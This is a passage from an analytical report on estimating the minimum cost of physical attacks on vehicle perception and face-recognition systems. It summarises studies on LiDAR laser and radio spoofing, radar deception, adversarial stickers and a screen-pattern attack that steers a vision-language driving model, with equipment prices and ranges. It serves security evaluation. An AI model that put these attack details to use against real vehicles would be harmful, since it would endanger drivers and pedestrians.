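*SLAMSpoof* (2025) used the same type of laser attack to disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. In tests on real ground vehicles, it shifted the estimate by more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, for three common positioning methods. Such attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as cities. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) changed the pattern of false points over time and was much more successful there. It also proposes a defence that compares the LiDAR's result with data from the vehicle's motion sensors, which many vehicles already carry. If this defence works, a maker could raise the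 attacker's costs without buying new hardware.

Jamming attacks are harder to defend against, because they leave almost random noise where the obstacle was. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that existing defenses cannot prevent dangerous failures such as missed pedestrians, and describes an attempt to rebuild the lost scene from the sensor's raw signal.

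Mirrors may be much cheaper than any laser. The attacks in *Seeing is Deceiving* need no custom-made parts. The paper measured how real mirrors affect a LiDAR in controlled experiments but tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, so it is too early to say that a mirror can replace the $2,300 device on a road.

### Electromagnetic interference

A LiDAR's circuits can pick up strong radio waves much as an antenna does. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this to distort the measured distances, remove points from the point cloud, shut the LiDAR down until someone restarted it, and add false points in a chosen shape, such as a pedestrian.

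The laboratory equipment cost about $52,000, nearly all of it for a $32,000 signal generator and a $20,000 amplifier. The antenna cost $15. Adding false points required two more devices, whose prices the team does not give. The team tested five LiDARs from 30 centimetres away and removed points on all of them, although on three models only part of the point cloud disappeared. The attack shut down two older models. The other three kept running, perhaps because their makers had improved how the sensors handle serious faults.

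Jin and colleagues then repeated the attack with cheaper equipment on one of the five, the VLP-16, an older rotating LiDAR popular with researchers. A $168 set distorted distances, removed points and shut the LiDAR down, but its generator could not shape the signal as needed to add false points. A $2,300 set produced all four effects.

The price of attacking the LiDAR therefore depends on what the attacker wants to do. Hiding an obstacle needs only the cheapest set, while making a pedestrian appear costs nearly 14 times as much. The cheapest set can also cause distance errors, which are the least harmful effect. In simulations with errors of up to 10 centimetres, five object detectors kept more than 92 per cent of their normal accuracy.

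The team needed the $52,000 set to search a wide range of signals for those that disturbed each LiDAR. The $168 set is useful only to someone who already knows which signals work. The attacker also has to know which LiDAR the car uses, and may want to buy one to practise on, but does not need to know anything about the car's software.

The attack's main weakness is its short range. On campus roads, with everything stationary, the laboratory equipment could hide a car from the VLP-16 at up to 5.5 metres. When the victim's vehicle was moving at less than 10 km/h, the team had to stay within about 4 metres. It hid its own car in 87 per cent of the LiDAR's frames while following close behind, and in 84 per cent from the roadside as the victim turned. To shut a LiDAR down, the team had to bring the antenna within 30 to 50 centimetres. Jin and colleagues imagine an attacker doing this by reaching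 out towards a car at a red light.

A laser reaches much further than the radio antenna but needs careful aim. The antenna could point 35 to 40 degrees off target and still hide an obstacle, so the radio attack saves the $700 that Sato and colleagues spent on tracking, but the attacker has to stay within a few metres of the victim. The radio team listed the effects its cheap sets produced but not the distances, so the road results can be attributed only to the $52,000 set.

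### Radar spoofing

Radar attacks have the least evidence on price. Xu and colleagues put radar spoofing in their class for attacks above $1,000, which has no upper limit, and only seven of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed attack radar alone. Researchers have used radio signals to create false obstacles, make real vehicles vanish and change an object's apparent speed. These attacks generally assume detailed knowledge of the target, and an attacker needs to understand radio engineering to produce a signal that the radar accepts.

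An attacker may avoid most of that expense. Khan and colleagues describe misleading radar with foil-wrapped objects, including those used in the experiment mentioned earlier that disturbed three types of sensor at once. Foil and cardboard cost very little, although someone has to work out the right shape and position first. The price of a transmitter is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum cost of deceiving a radar.

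### Several sensors and vision-language driving systems

According to Khan and colleagues, only six of the 48 studies involve attacks on the stage where a vehicle combines its sensor data. They designed their own attack, which uses an infrared laser against the camera and a second laser against the LiDAR so that both sensors report the same nonexistent object. It worked in a digital simulation.

At a rough guess, the hardware would cost less than $15,000, or under $9,000 with the cheaper signal generator. A light source for the camera costs up to $1,000 according to the survey by Xu and colleagues, and the full bench setup of LiDAR equipment used by Sato and colleagues cost $13,700. But the two false objects have to stay in the same place as the car approaches, and nobody has shown on a road how much extra work that takes.

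Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which plans the car's path from camera images and instructions in words. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, attacked such a model with a screen on the back of another car. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car, shows computed patterns on the screen, watches how the victim's car steers, and changes the pattern if it does not turn enough. The aim is to lead a driverless taxi to a place the attacker chooses without the taxi breaking traffic rules or the passenger noticing.

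In simulation, the attack diverted the victim to the chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. It also worked on a second, older type of driving system. The physical test used a Donkey Car, a small model car, so its conditions were very different from those of a taxi in traffic. The attacker must first compute a bank of patterns from maps and street images of the city, which takes machine-learning expertise. On the road, the attack needs a car with a large rear display, cameras and satellite positioning. An attacker who had to buy everything would probably spend more on the car than on all the rest, while one who already owned a car would pay mainly for the display.

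### Comparing the prices with the €10,000 line

The table lists the attacks for which researchers give a price or price class. As before, one dollar counts as one euro. The last column applies ENISA's price limit for standard equipment.

| Attack | Effect | Tested conditions | Equipment price | Every device up to €10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed speed signs (Morgulis and colleagues) | Production car misreads the limit | Test track, 30–70 km/h | Under $100, by class | Yes |
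| Projected light (Xu and colleagues) | Camera detects false objects or lanes | Various | Up to $1,000, by class | Yes |
| LiDAR laser (Sato and colleagues) | Pedestrian disappears | Private road, 60 km/h, up to 110 m | $2,300, plus $11,400 of bench equipment | Yes |
| Radio interference, laboratory set (Jin and colleagues) | Distorts, removes or adds points, or shuts LiDAR down | Five LiDARs at 30 cm; one on a road at under 10 km/h | About $52,000, plus two devices for adding points | No |
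| Radio interference, cheapest set (Jin and colleagues) | As above, but adds no points | One older LiDAR | $168 | Yes |
| Radio interference, middle set (Jin and colleagues) | All four effects | One older LiDAR | $2,300 | Yes |
| Radar transmitter (Xu and colleagues) | False or missing objects | Various | Over $1,000, by class | Unclear |

The €10,000 line applies to each device separately, so the moving-vehicle attack counts as standard even though the whole bench cost $13,700, because its most expensive item was a $6,700 signal generator. In the $52,000 set, only the generator and the amplifier exceed €10,000, and the cheaper sets replaced both.

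An analyst who considered only price would therefore rate the equipment as standard for nearly every attack in the table. But someone had to select and assemble the parts of both LiDAR devices, which could make them bespoke under ISO/SAE 21434. One analyst could rate the $2,300 device as standard because its parts are cheap, while another could rate it as bespoke because no shop sells it complete.

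The budgets in the adversary profiles separate these attacks better. A vandal with €1,000 could pay for the stickers, a projector or the $168 radio set. The student group could also afford the LiDAR laser, particularly if it borrowed a signal generator. The vandal's obstacle with the radio set is skill, which equipment prices don't measure.

### What the prices leave out

Wages are probably the largest omission. If the moving-vehicle study took its nine authors a combined total of only 12 months, their time would be worth €120,000 at the rate assumed earlier, almost nine times the price of all the bench equipment. Leaving wages out makes the figure too low for anyone who has to hire researchers, though not for students who work unpaid.

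Published prices also leave out most failures. Even Morgulis and colleagues, who are unusually open about their failures, report only the signs from one pipeline. A price based on one successful sign excludes the rejected candidates and the printed signs that had no effect, so it is again too low. The error is largest for attacks that depend on transfer, because the attacker cannot know in advance which attempt will work.

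Test vehicles and sensors raise the true cost further. The $13,700 excludes the car, several LiDARs, automated development vehicle and inflatable obstacle that Sato and colleagues needed. Jin and colleagues experimented on five LiDARs. But adding the full cost of the research would overstate an attacker's cost, because researchers test several models to show that a weakness is widespread, while an attacker interested in one car needs only the LiDAR fitted to it.

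Laboratory and track time has a similar effect. An attacker without a laboratory would have to rent one or work more slowly in a garage, and renting a private road for a rehearsal would add to the cost. The stated price is therefore too low for such an attacker, and too high for a university team that already has the rooms and the signal generator.

Research equipment often inflates the price of an attack, because a laboratory buys instruments that can test many settings and an attacker needs only the setting that works. The fall from $52,000 to $168 is the clearest example, and the replacement for the $6,700 generator is another. These savings offset the wages missing from the price, and may well exceed them for someone who repeats a known attack.

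The price understates what an attack would cost anyone who wants to avoid arrest, by an amount that varies widely between attacks. Xu and colleagues count projectors and lasers, but not stickers, as attacks that expose the attacker. The LiDAR device in the 60 km/h test stood two metres from the lane, and the radio attacker has to come even closer. A cautious attacker would have to pay for a disguise, for remote control or for somebody else to take the risk.

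The prices are also for affecting sensors, which may fall well short of causing the harm *H* in the cost-threshold claim. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial automated vehicle, and they acknowledge that its other sensors and safety measures could change the outcome. An attacker can remove points from one older LiDAR for $168. If the car's camera still detects the obstacle and the car brakes, causing a crash will cost more, and nobody has published how much.

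## Whether a minimum cost can be measured

The cheapest published attack sets an upper bound on the minimum cost, no matter how many other teams fail. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence, because they show only that certain people did not succeed with a certain method in certain conditions.

A manufacturer that claims the minimum cost of a successful attack is above *B* must show that every attack costing *B* or less fails. A list of failed attacks cannot show this, because it leaves out attacks that nobody has tried.

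A failed search is evidence that no cheap attack exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find one if it existed. Suppose engineers think an attack under €10,000 is as likely to exist as not, and that their testers would find an existing one 60 per cent of the time. If the testers find nothing, the probability that one exists falls from 50 to 29 per cent. If they would find an existing attack only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 47 per cent.

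### Spoof tests of face recognition

Face recognition has the fullest record of testing against a fixed attack budget. Holding a photograph or a mask up to a phone's camera is also a physical attack on a perception system, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, describes how to test whether the software notices. The standard covers only attacks at the camera and leaves out the security of the system as a whole, according to ISO (2023). It also has no pass mark. The American laboratory iBeta supplies its own, together with a budget for the attacker:

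| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials per attack type | Up to $30 | Up to $300 | Limit eased |
| Test time per attack type | 8 hours | 24 hours | 56 hours |
| Typical attacks | Photographs, paper masks, short videos | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation | Custom-made, hyper-realistic masks |
| Attack types | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Attacks in total | 900 | 750 | 450 per phone |

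The material limits for the first two levels come from iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), which allows no successful attacks at Level 1 and a success rate of up to 1 per cent at Level 2. The tests have changed little since. iBeta's *Verigram PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) records 900 attacks in August 2026, and its *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) records 750. None of the attacks in either test succeeded. The material limit for Level 2 was still $300 in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2*.

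iBeta launched Level 3 in June 2025. Its staff explained in a sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, that they buy masks from around the world, have artists make pieces that mimic the movements the software asks for, and adjust the lighting to suit the attack. Yoti was the first company to pass, in January 2026, while several others were still trying, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*. A month later Incode's software resisted 450 attacks on each of two phones, as iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) records. Shufti followed in May against silicone, urethane and resin masks, according to Biometric Update's *Shufti biometric PAD clears iBeta Level 3 with 0 errors*.

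Levels 1 and 2 come close to a cost threshold because a buyer knows roughly how much the testers could spend. But the price limits leave out most of the effort. At the €10,000 a month assumed earlier for a specialist, eight hours of testing cost about €500, many times the $30 of materials, and the testers also need time to prepare. Level 3 is a harder test, but it has no price limit, so a pass doesn't correspond to any particular budget.

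The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, grades attacks by time, skill and equipment rather than cost. Under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a layman can prepare a Level A attack in a day with standard equipment. A Level B attack takes up to a week and requires some proficiency and perhaps specialised equipment. A Level C attack takes longer and requires experts. Laboratories test six types of attack from Level A and eight from Level B, but none from Level C.

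FIDO leaves out two factors of the attack-potential method, knowledge of the product and access to it, because an attacker can buy a sample. The same reasoning applies to most cars. FIDO also expects to revise its levels as knowledge of the attacks spreads.

Its pass marks are more lenient than iBeta's. Testers try each type of attack 150 times, and a product for unlocking devices may let through up to 22 attempts at the lower grade or 10 at the higher. For remote identity checks, the limit is 10 for any one type and 84 out of 2,100 overall. New Zealand's government also set a rate in 2026, requiring at least 95 per cent resistance to defined attack types, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand sets thresholds for liveness detection in rules defining trusted assurance*. Such rules limit how often the tested attacks succeed, and they account for an attacker's budget only through the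 choice of attacks.

### What 150 failed attacks prove

If an attack succeeds with probability *s* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* tries is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

> *s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

For 150 tries the bound is about 2 per cent. How reassuring that is depends on how many tries the attacker gets. FIDO requires remote identity services to stop after five tries, which at 2 per cent each give the attacker about a 10 per cent chance of success. A car cannot impose such a limit on a road sign. If a thousand cars with the same software pass a sign with a sticker on it each day, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of missing the sign, about 20 will miss it daily.

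The tries are also less independent than the formula assumes. Under iBeta's 2022 rules for Level 1, ten people served as models, so each type of attack was tried about 15 times per face. If a mask of a given face either always works or never does, the laboratory has in effect run only ten independent trials, and the bound rises from 2 to 26 per cent. FIDO's tests use 15 people with ten tries each, so the same assumption would give a bound of 18 per cent even if no attack worked.

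Pooling different attacks can also hide a weakness to one of them. If a laboratory applies the 1 per cent limit to all 750 attacks at Level 2 together, up to seven can succeed. All seven could use the same kind of mask, which would then have worked in nearly 5 per cent of its tries.

Retests weaken the evidence further. iBeta lets a client that fails in the testing phase retry once. If one kind of mask defeats a product in one of every hundred attempts on average, the product has a 22 per cent chance of getting through a test of 150 attempts undefeated. Allowing one retest raises that chance to 39 per cent, even if the product hasn't improved. Buyers may never learn of the first test. FIDO, for example, lets the vendor decide who else sees a laboratory's report.

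These calculations cover only the kinds of attack that the laboratory tested. The testing company BixeLab makes much the same point in Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*, saying that the meaning of a result depends on the instruments, method and product version used in the test.

FaceTec's face-recognition software passed two levels of laboratory testing, but this did not show that every cheap attack on it would fail. It passed Level 1 in August 2018 after about 1,500 attacks had all failed, according to FaceTec. Biometric Update's *FaceTec launches first biometric bounty program for liveness detection spoofing* reports that it had also passed Level 2 by the time the company offered a public reward for spoofs in 2019. Early in that programme, the company paid two rewards of $30,000 for attacks in the simplest category. The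 attackers had found that certain screens, manipulated in a certain way, could fool the software, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec triples scope and payout in Spoof Bounty*. The laboratory did not necessarily miss anything, because the software may have changed between the tests and these attacks.

### Running the same test on a car

In a face test, one person looks into a phone from about arm's length, and the software can prompt the person to retake a poor picture. A car has to interpret whatever is in front of it, at any distance and in any weather, without being able to request a better picture.

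The difference affects the cost of each trial. At iBeta's Level 1, 150 attacks and 50 genuine attempts have to fit into eight hours, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. Suppose that an approach on a test track takes five minutes, including the drive back, and that the track, car and crew cost €500 an hour (both figures are invented). Then 150 approaches would cost €6,250, which any carmaker can afford. But three speeds, three kinds of light, two kinds of weather and five different signs make 90 combinations, and running 150 approaches for each would cost about €560,000 for a single type of attack. Khan and colleagues' survey lists 20 attack methods. Testing all 20 this way would cost more than €11 million, and the carmaker would have to repeat the tests after a major software update.

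In practice, engineers would simplify the test. They could drop combinations that hardly matter, or run most of the approaches in a simulator and check a sample on the track. That would make the test affordable, provided the simulator reproduces the details an attack depends on, such as how a printed colour looks through a particular camera in low sun.

The number of attack types is a harder problem, because a type can contain attacks of very different quality. FIDO defines a type by its production method, so all paper masks made to the same recipe count as one type. This is reasonable for masks, since a second mask of the same face will be much like the first. But "a computed pattern printed on vinyl" is also a single production method, and it covers more patterns than anyone could ever print, of which an attacker needs only one that works. The speed-limit signs that Morgulis and colleagues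 had screened worked around 40 per cent of the time, against less than 5 per cent expected without screening, although the materials and printing were the same. If a laboratory had printed 150 unscreened patterns and seen no success, its 2 per cent bound would not have applied to the patterns an attacker would choose.

A test for vehicles would therefore have to limit the search for a pattern as well as the materials. The laboratory could give its testers €300 for printing, a month of a specialist's time, a car of the target model and a fixed amount of computing to find the best sticker they can. A pass would mean that this team had failed to find a working sticker within that budget. This is a narrower claim than a minimum cost, but it is still a claim about cost.

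Such a test would also need regular repeats. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security, which runs its own trials of identity-checking software, plans tougher datasets, recurring tests and named results for its next round. Even after years of organised testing, Stephanie Schuckers, who helped write FIDO's requirements, called spoof detection "still not a solved problem" in 2025 slides (Schuckers, 2025).

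### Letting a market set the price

A maker can also offer money for a working attack and see who claims it, instead of choosing the attacks in advance. Schechter's measure, the cost of breaking a system, is the lowest *expected* cost for anyone to find a weakness and exploit it. Schechter then derived a bound in each direction:

- If a buyer pays a reward for a working attack, the cost to break the system was no higher than that reward, since a criminal could have bought the same attack for the same money.
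- If a standing reward goes unclaimed after the developer has repaired every known weakness, the cost to break the system is at least the reward, because anyone able to find an attack for less would have done so and collected the difference.

Schechter's precedent came from cryptography. The company RSA offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break keys of the kind it sold, and he thought the unclaimed prize money may have helped its system become an industry standard.

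The developer can avoid overpaying by starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody claims it. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) gives the example of a fictional company that offers $250 for a security flaw and pays out four times, after which the reward rises to $1,018 over 32 days without a claim. The company can advertise that figure as a lower bound on the cost of finding a flaw, though Ozment notes that it is only approximate because a tester also has to consider transaction costs and the risk of earning nothing.

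The risk of finding nothing matters a great deal for a cost threshold. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of finding an attack will spend at most €5,000 looking for it when the reward is €50,000. An attack that takes €6,000 of work can therefore stay hidden while the reward goes unclaimed. Schechter's measure includes this risk, since an attacker would need ten €6,000 searches on average, for an expected cost of €60,000. The cost floor is only €6,000, because it is the price of the cheapest path that works, which is what a lucky attacker spends. Expected cost is arguably the better guide to what a single sensible attacker will do, but when thousands of hobbyists try things for fun, some will be lucky and spend only €6,000.

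People who already have an attack may also decline to sell it. According to Ozment, the producer will not learn of a flaw if its finder would rather exploit it, or if the black market pays more than the reward. An extortionist targeting a fleet of vehicles, for example, would rather use a perception attack than sell it. HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes, also found in work with researchers from MIT and Harvard that price alone does not control the market for undisclosed flaws (*The Wolves of Vuln Street*).

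#### What a spoof cost in practice

FaceTec's programme is the nearest thing to a market price for a physical attack on perception. By the time the company raised the total on offer to $600,000, about 10,000 people had taken part and the software had resisted more than 130,000 attacks. Only two attacks had earned a reward, an average success rate of about one in 65,000. That average is misleading because whoever discovered the trick with the screen could presumably have repeated it at will until FaceTec retrained its networks.

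By Schechter's reasoning, the two payments showed that the cost to break the software was at most $30,000. The true cost was probably far lower, since the attack used a screen. The reward measured what FaceTec was willing to pay. According to ID Tech Wire, the company initially offered $15,000 for a spoof with a photograph or video, $10,000 for one with a latex or silicone mask, and $5,000 for one with a highly realistic sculpture. The rewards were thus highest for the attacks that cost the least, presumably because FaceTec cared most about attacks that anyone could carry out. The company later raised the rewards to $15,000 for masks and $20,000 for sculptures.

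#### Contests for cars

Vehicle hacking contests do not pay for attacks on perception. Pwn2Own Automotive, which Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative has held in Tokyo since 2024, paid more than $1.3 million at its first event for break-ins to infotainment units, chargers and a Tesla's computers. Later events have kept to similar targets. All of these attacks go through software or a data connection, so a team that could hide a stop sign with a sticker or a pedestrian with a laser would have had no category to enter. The prizes may be a good guide to the price of hacking a car's modem, but not to the cost of fooling its cameras.

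Brokers who buy undisclosed flaws for resale also set prices, mainly for flaws in phones and widely used software. Nobody appears to publish prices for sticker patterns or LiDAR pulse sequences, perhaps only because few buyers want them yet.

A carmaker could fill the gap with its own standing reward, for instance €50,000 for any object or signal that makes a named model run a stop sign on at least half of its approaches in daylight. Checking a claim would cost much more than in Schechter's scheme, where testers must submit a program that demonstrates the flaw and anyone with a computer can run it. The carmaker would need a car, a driver and a day on a track. Schechter's scheme allows an entry fee to cover the cost of checking, but a fee of several thousand euros would deter the students the carmaker most wants to hear from. Lending out cars or sensors might attract more attempts than raising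 the prize, since many people don't try because they lack the equipment.

The carmaker would also have to fix each weakness before it could treat the next unclaimed reward as a lower bound on the cost of an attack. Software companies can often fix a weakness in days, but retraining a perception network and repeating its safety tests may take months. During that time, the minimum cost is no higher than the cost of the attack already demonstrated.

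A market for attacks may be more useful for comparing cars than for measuring the cost of attacking one. Schechter pointed out that a company can pay for an attack on a competitor's product without the competitor's consent. A consumer organisation could offer €5,000 per model for producing the same effect on ten popular models. If testers claimed the reward for four of them within a month, buyers would learn something about those four, even if nobody knew how much higher the reward would have to be for the other six. Ozment thinks such rewards are mainly valuable for this sort of comparison.

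### Measuring how hard a red team has to work

A red team is a group of experts whom an organisation asks to attack its own system. In *Adversary work factor as a metric for information assurance* (2000), Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed using the effort such a team needs as a measure of security. They hypothesised that an adversary's work factor is "a quantifiable metric" that reveals a system's relative strengths and weaknesses. Bellevue University quotes this hypothesis in its course material and compares the idea with burglary ratings for safes.

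Some customers have written requirements in this form. Slides by Sanders describe a messaging system that had to keep all its critical functions running under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months to plan, and stop 95 per cent of attacks from reaching their goal for 12 hours. A vehicle maker could use almost the same format, but "Class-A" is imprecise, so two laboratories could both hire excellent teams and get different results.

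The team matters so much because finding a new attack depends partly on insight. McDermott (2000) calls a large part of penetration testing "art rather than science", and says that it needs detailed knowledge of the particular product and insight that can't be reduced to a procedure. He also notes that teams with a set process use their resources better, so a common procedure would remove some of the variation between teams. Perception adds more variation because attacks on it draw on very different skills. A team of machine-learning specialists will spend its three months on stickers and may never think of using a mirror, while an optics group may hide an obstacle with one in the first week.

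Even if teams are interchangeable, an expensive failed attempt cannot rule out a much less expensive successful attack. Suppose five teams of four people each work for six months without success, and every team has the same constant chance of a breakthrough each month. At €10,000 per person per month, the exercise costs €1.2 million. After 30 team-months without success, the rate could still be as high as 3/30, or one breakthrough per ten team-months, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who spends €40,000 to fund one such team for one month would succeed about 10 per cent of the time.

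The same calculation gives a general price for this kind of evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than a fraction *f* of attackers with budget *B* would succeed, a maker needs about 3/*f* independent failures by people who each spent the whole budget:

> cost of the evidence ≈ 3*B*/*f*

For a €10,000 attacker and a limit of one in a hundred, testing would cost €3 million. A large carmaker could pay this once, though perhaps not for every software release. For an organisation with €1 million, the cost rises to €300 million. Experiments might therefore show that a car resists hobbyists, but they could hardly show that it resists a well-funded gang.

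Real exercises have been far smaller. *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise* describes one that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored from October 2002 to May 2003, and says such exercises are rare because they are very expensive.

#### Checking the searchers

A maker can learn more from a few exercises by measuring how good the searchers are. One way is to give the team an older version of the software for which the maker already knows ten working attacks, tell the team nothing about them, and count how many it finds. Finding eight would show that a clean result from that team is informative, while finding only one would not. The method is limited because the known attacks are ones somebody has already found, and the unknown ones may be harder to find.

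Two teams working separately can also provide a rough estimate of how many attacks remain undiscovered. If one team finds 10 attacks and the other finds 8, with 4 in common, the second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's attacks. If it also found 40 per cent of all possible attacks, the total is 8/0.4, or 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from marked and recaptured fish. The estimate is too low if some attacks are much harder to find than others, because both teams then tend to find the easy ones. It also does not show what the missing attacks cost. A small overlap still strongly suggests that a third team would find new attacks.

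Automated attackers could make the measurement less dependent on people. An AI model with a fixed computing budget can repeat the same search on every software release, and its cost is easy to record, as with the attack on the HAWK signature scheme. Carmakers could compare releases this way, at least for patterns that a computer can evaluate. Someone would still have to print the sticker and drive past it to test it, and the result would be out of date as soon as a better model appeared.

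### Mathematical guarantees

Tests and prices can never cover every attack path below the threshold, but a proof can for the attacks it applies to. According to Sandia's *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), it would be enough for the defender to prove so many attack steps impossible that no path leads from the attacker's starting point to the goal.

Randomised smoothing, mentioned earlier, gives such a proof for neural networks. If the random noise has standard deviation σ and the network's most frequent answer comes up with probability *q*, no change to the image smaller than

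> *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*q*)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixel values.

*R* measures image change, so finding a minimum cost means working out what an attacker must pay to change the image by more than *R*. With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a total change of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A sticker that covers 2,000 pixels stays within the guarantee only if it alters their values by about 1.5 per cent of full brightness on average, and any sticker that a driver would notice exceeds that. A change outside the guarantee does not necessarily fool the network, but the proof no longer rules it out, so the minimum cost that the proof can establish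 is no more than the price of a strip of tape.

Other methods guarantee the answer against any pattern at all, provided that it stays within a patch of limited area. These suit stickers much better. To get from area to money, let *c*(*a*) be the price of the cheapest sticker with area *a*. If the guarantee covers every patch up to area *a*\*, then

> cost of a successful sticker attack ≥ *c*(*a*\*)

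However, *c* hardly rises as the certified area grows. At an assumed printing price of €50 per square metre, a sticker 15 centimetres across costs about €1 and one 30 centimetres across costs about €5. Quadrupling the certified area would be a considerable technical achievement for the maker, but it would add only about €4 to the attacker's costs.

A sticker's size matters more if someone is checking for stickers. Suppose the road authority reliably removes any sticker wider than 30 centimetres within a day, while smaller ones stay up for weeks. If the network is guaranteed to resist the smaller ones, an attacker who wants a month of effect has to come back about 30 times, and each visit takes an hour and risks arrest. The guarantee and the inspections together impose a real cost, although neither does so alone. The resulting figure would depend as much on the road authority as on the network.

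Such guarantees hold only for some images. If a proof covers 80 per cent of a test set, the attacker can still choose a junction, an hour and a viewing angle from the remaining 20 per cent. Each guarantee also covers only one network's answer on one image, whereas the harm described in a cost claim depends on everything the car does during an approach. To support such a claim, the maker would have to show that the guarantee holds at enough points along every approach that matters.

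### Physical limits

Physics constrains every attacker, however skilled, so it looks like a better source of lower bounds. To overwrite a LiDAR's measurement, an attacker has to deliver light that is at least as strong as the genuine echo at the sensor. We can estimate the power required from assumed but plausible figures.

A LiDAR sends out a 75-watt pulse. An object 30 metres away reflects half of it in all directions, and the sensor's 5-square-centimetre lens catches about 7 millionths of a watt. The attacker's beam travels straight to the sensor and loses nothing by scattering, but it has to be wide enough to hit the lens despite errors in aim. The power needed is

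> echo power × (area of the attacker's spot ÷ area of the lens)

For an attacker 100 metres away whose aim may be off by one degree in any direction, the laser spot must be 3.5 metres across, which requires a peak power of about 0.13 watts. If the aim is ten times more accurate, the spot can shrink to 35 centimetres and the laser needs a hundredth of the power, a little over a milliwatt. The attacker can therefore buy a stronger laser or a better tracking system, and a lower bound on the attacker's cost has to use the cheapest combination of the two.

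In this ideal case, a laser diode costing at most a few tens of euros can reach even the higher figure. Real attacks need more, partly because the sensor is pointed in other directions most of the time, and Sato and colleagues used two lasers to hide a pedestrian reliably. But these extra requirements come from how present attacks work, and a cleverer attack might avoid some of them. A bound that holds for every possible laser attack can include only the very small requirements that physics imposes on all of them.

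For a given aiming error, the power an attack needs rises with the square of the attacker's distance. Keeping attackers farther away would therefore raise the physical minimum, but a carmaker cannot do that on a public road, where anyone may stand nearby. The minimum power sets a minimum cost only where someone controls access, such as at a fenced mine or a port.

The speed of light sets a stricter limit on attackers who copy a LiDAR's unpredictably coded pulses, as explained earlier. To fake an obstacle 15 metres ahead, they must bring the copying device within 15 metres. No amount of money removes this limit, so the maker can rule out distant copying without estimating its price. The attacker also risks being seen, because the device has to be at the roadside or in a nearby car.

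## How reuse, transfer and published tools lower the cost

Most attack costs fall once somebody has made the attack work, although physical limits stay the same. A team may need half a year to find a pattern that hides a stop sign from a car, but anyone with a printer can then repeat the attack in an afternoon. A manufacturer that reports an attack's cost therefore has to state whether the figure covers developing the attack or repeating it.

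### Devising an attack and repeating it

Smartcard evaluators score the effort of identifying an attack separately from the effort of exploiting it. In ENISA's guidance, identification is the effort of creating an attack and demonstrating that it works on the product, including building any test equipment. Exploitation is the effort of repeating the attack on another copy of the product. The general Common Criteria method doesn't make this distinction. The smartcard industry added it because companies that rely on a certificate need to know how much effort an attack will take once its instructions are on the internet.

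The evaluators assume that the first attacker writes a script with complete step-by-step instructions and that someone else then follows it. The script lists the equipment, explains any mathematics and gives details that took a long time to find, such as where and when to disturb a chip. The follower can therefore often repeat the attack with less time, skill and knowledge. If the first attacker has extracted a master key that all the cards share, the script includes the key, so the follower has nothing left to do and exploitation scores no points.

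ENISA calls this full sharing a worst case, because rival criminal groups that attack for profit may keep their methods to themselves. Full sharing is a more realistic assumption here, because much of the work on vehicle perception comes from universities, which publish it. But a published paper often leaves out details needed to repeat the attack. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild three published attacks on road signs from the papers, with advice from the original researchers, because none of the three teams had released its code.

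### The arithmetic of reuse

If developing an attack costs *F* and each use costs *m*, an attacker who uses it *n* times pays

> cost per attack = *F*/*n* + *m*

A follower who gets a complete script for free pays only *m*.

One expert develops the sticker attack in six months, so at €10,000 a month *F* is €60,000. If each use takes a €5 sticker and an hour of work at about €60, *m* is about €65.

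For a roadside laser, we can add the 12 months of combined labour assumed earlier to the price of the bench equipment that Sato and colleagues bought, which gives about €131,400. Each attacker also needs the €2,300 device, but can use it again and again. Assume that each use takes four hours, or €250 of labour. The cost per attack is then:

| Number of uses | Sticker, developer | Sticker, follower | Laser, developer | Laser, follower |
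|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €60,065 | €65 | €133,950 | €2,550 |
| 10 | €6,065 | €65 | €13,620 | €480 |
| 100 | €665 | €65 | €1,587 | €273 |
| 1,000 | €125 | €65 | €384 | €252 |

The developer's average cost per attack falls quickly with reuse, as it did for the shared primes in the Logjam attack, but the developer still has to pay the total. Somebody with €10,000 cannot pay for six months of an expert's time, however often they plan to use the result. The average matters to attackers who want to make a profit. The gang in the earlier example spent €20,000 to stage a collision and claim €15,000 from an insurer. If €19,000 of that spending was development and each repeat costs €1,000, the gang loses €5,000 on one collision, but two cost €21,000 and bring in €30,000.

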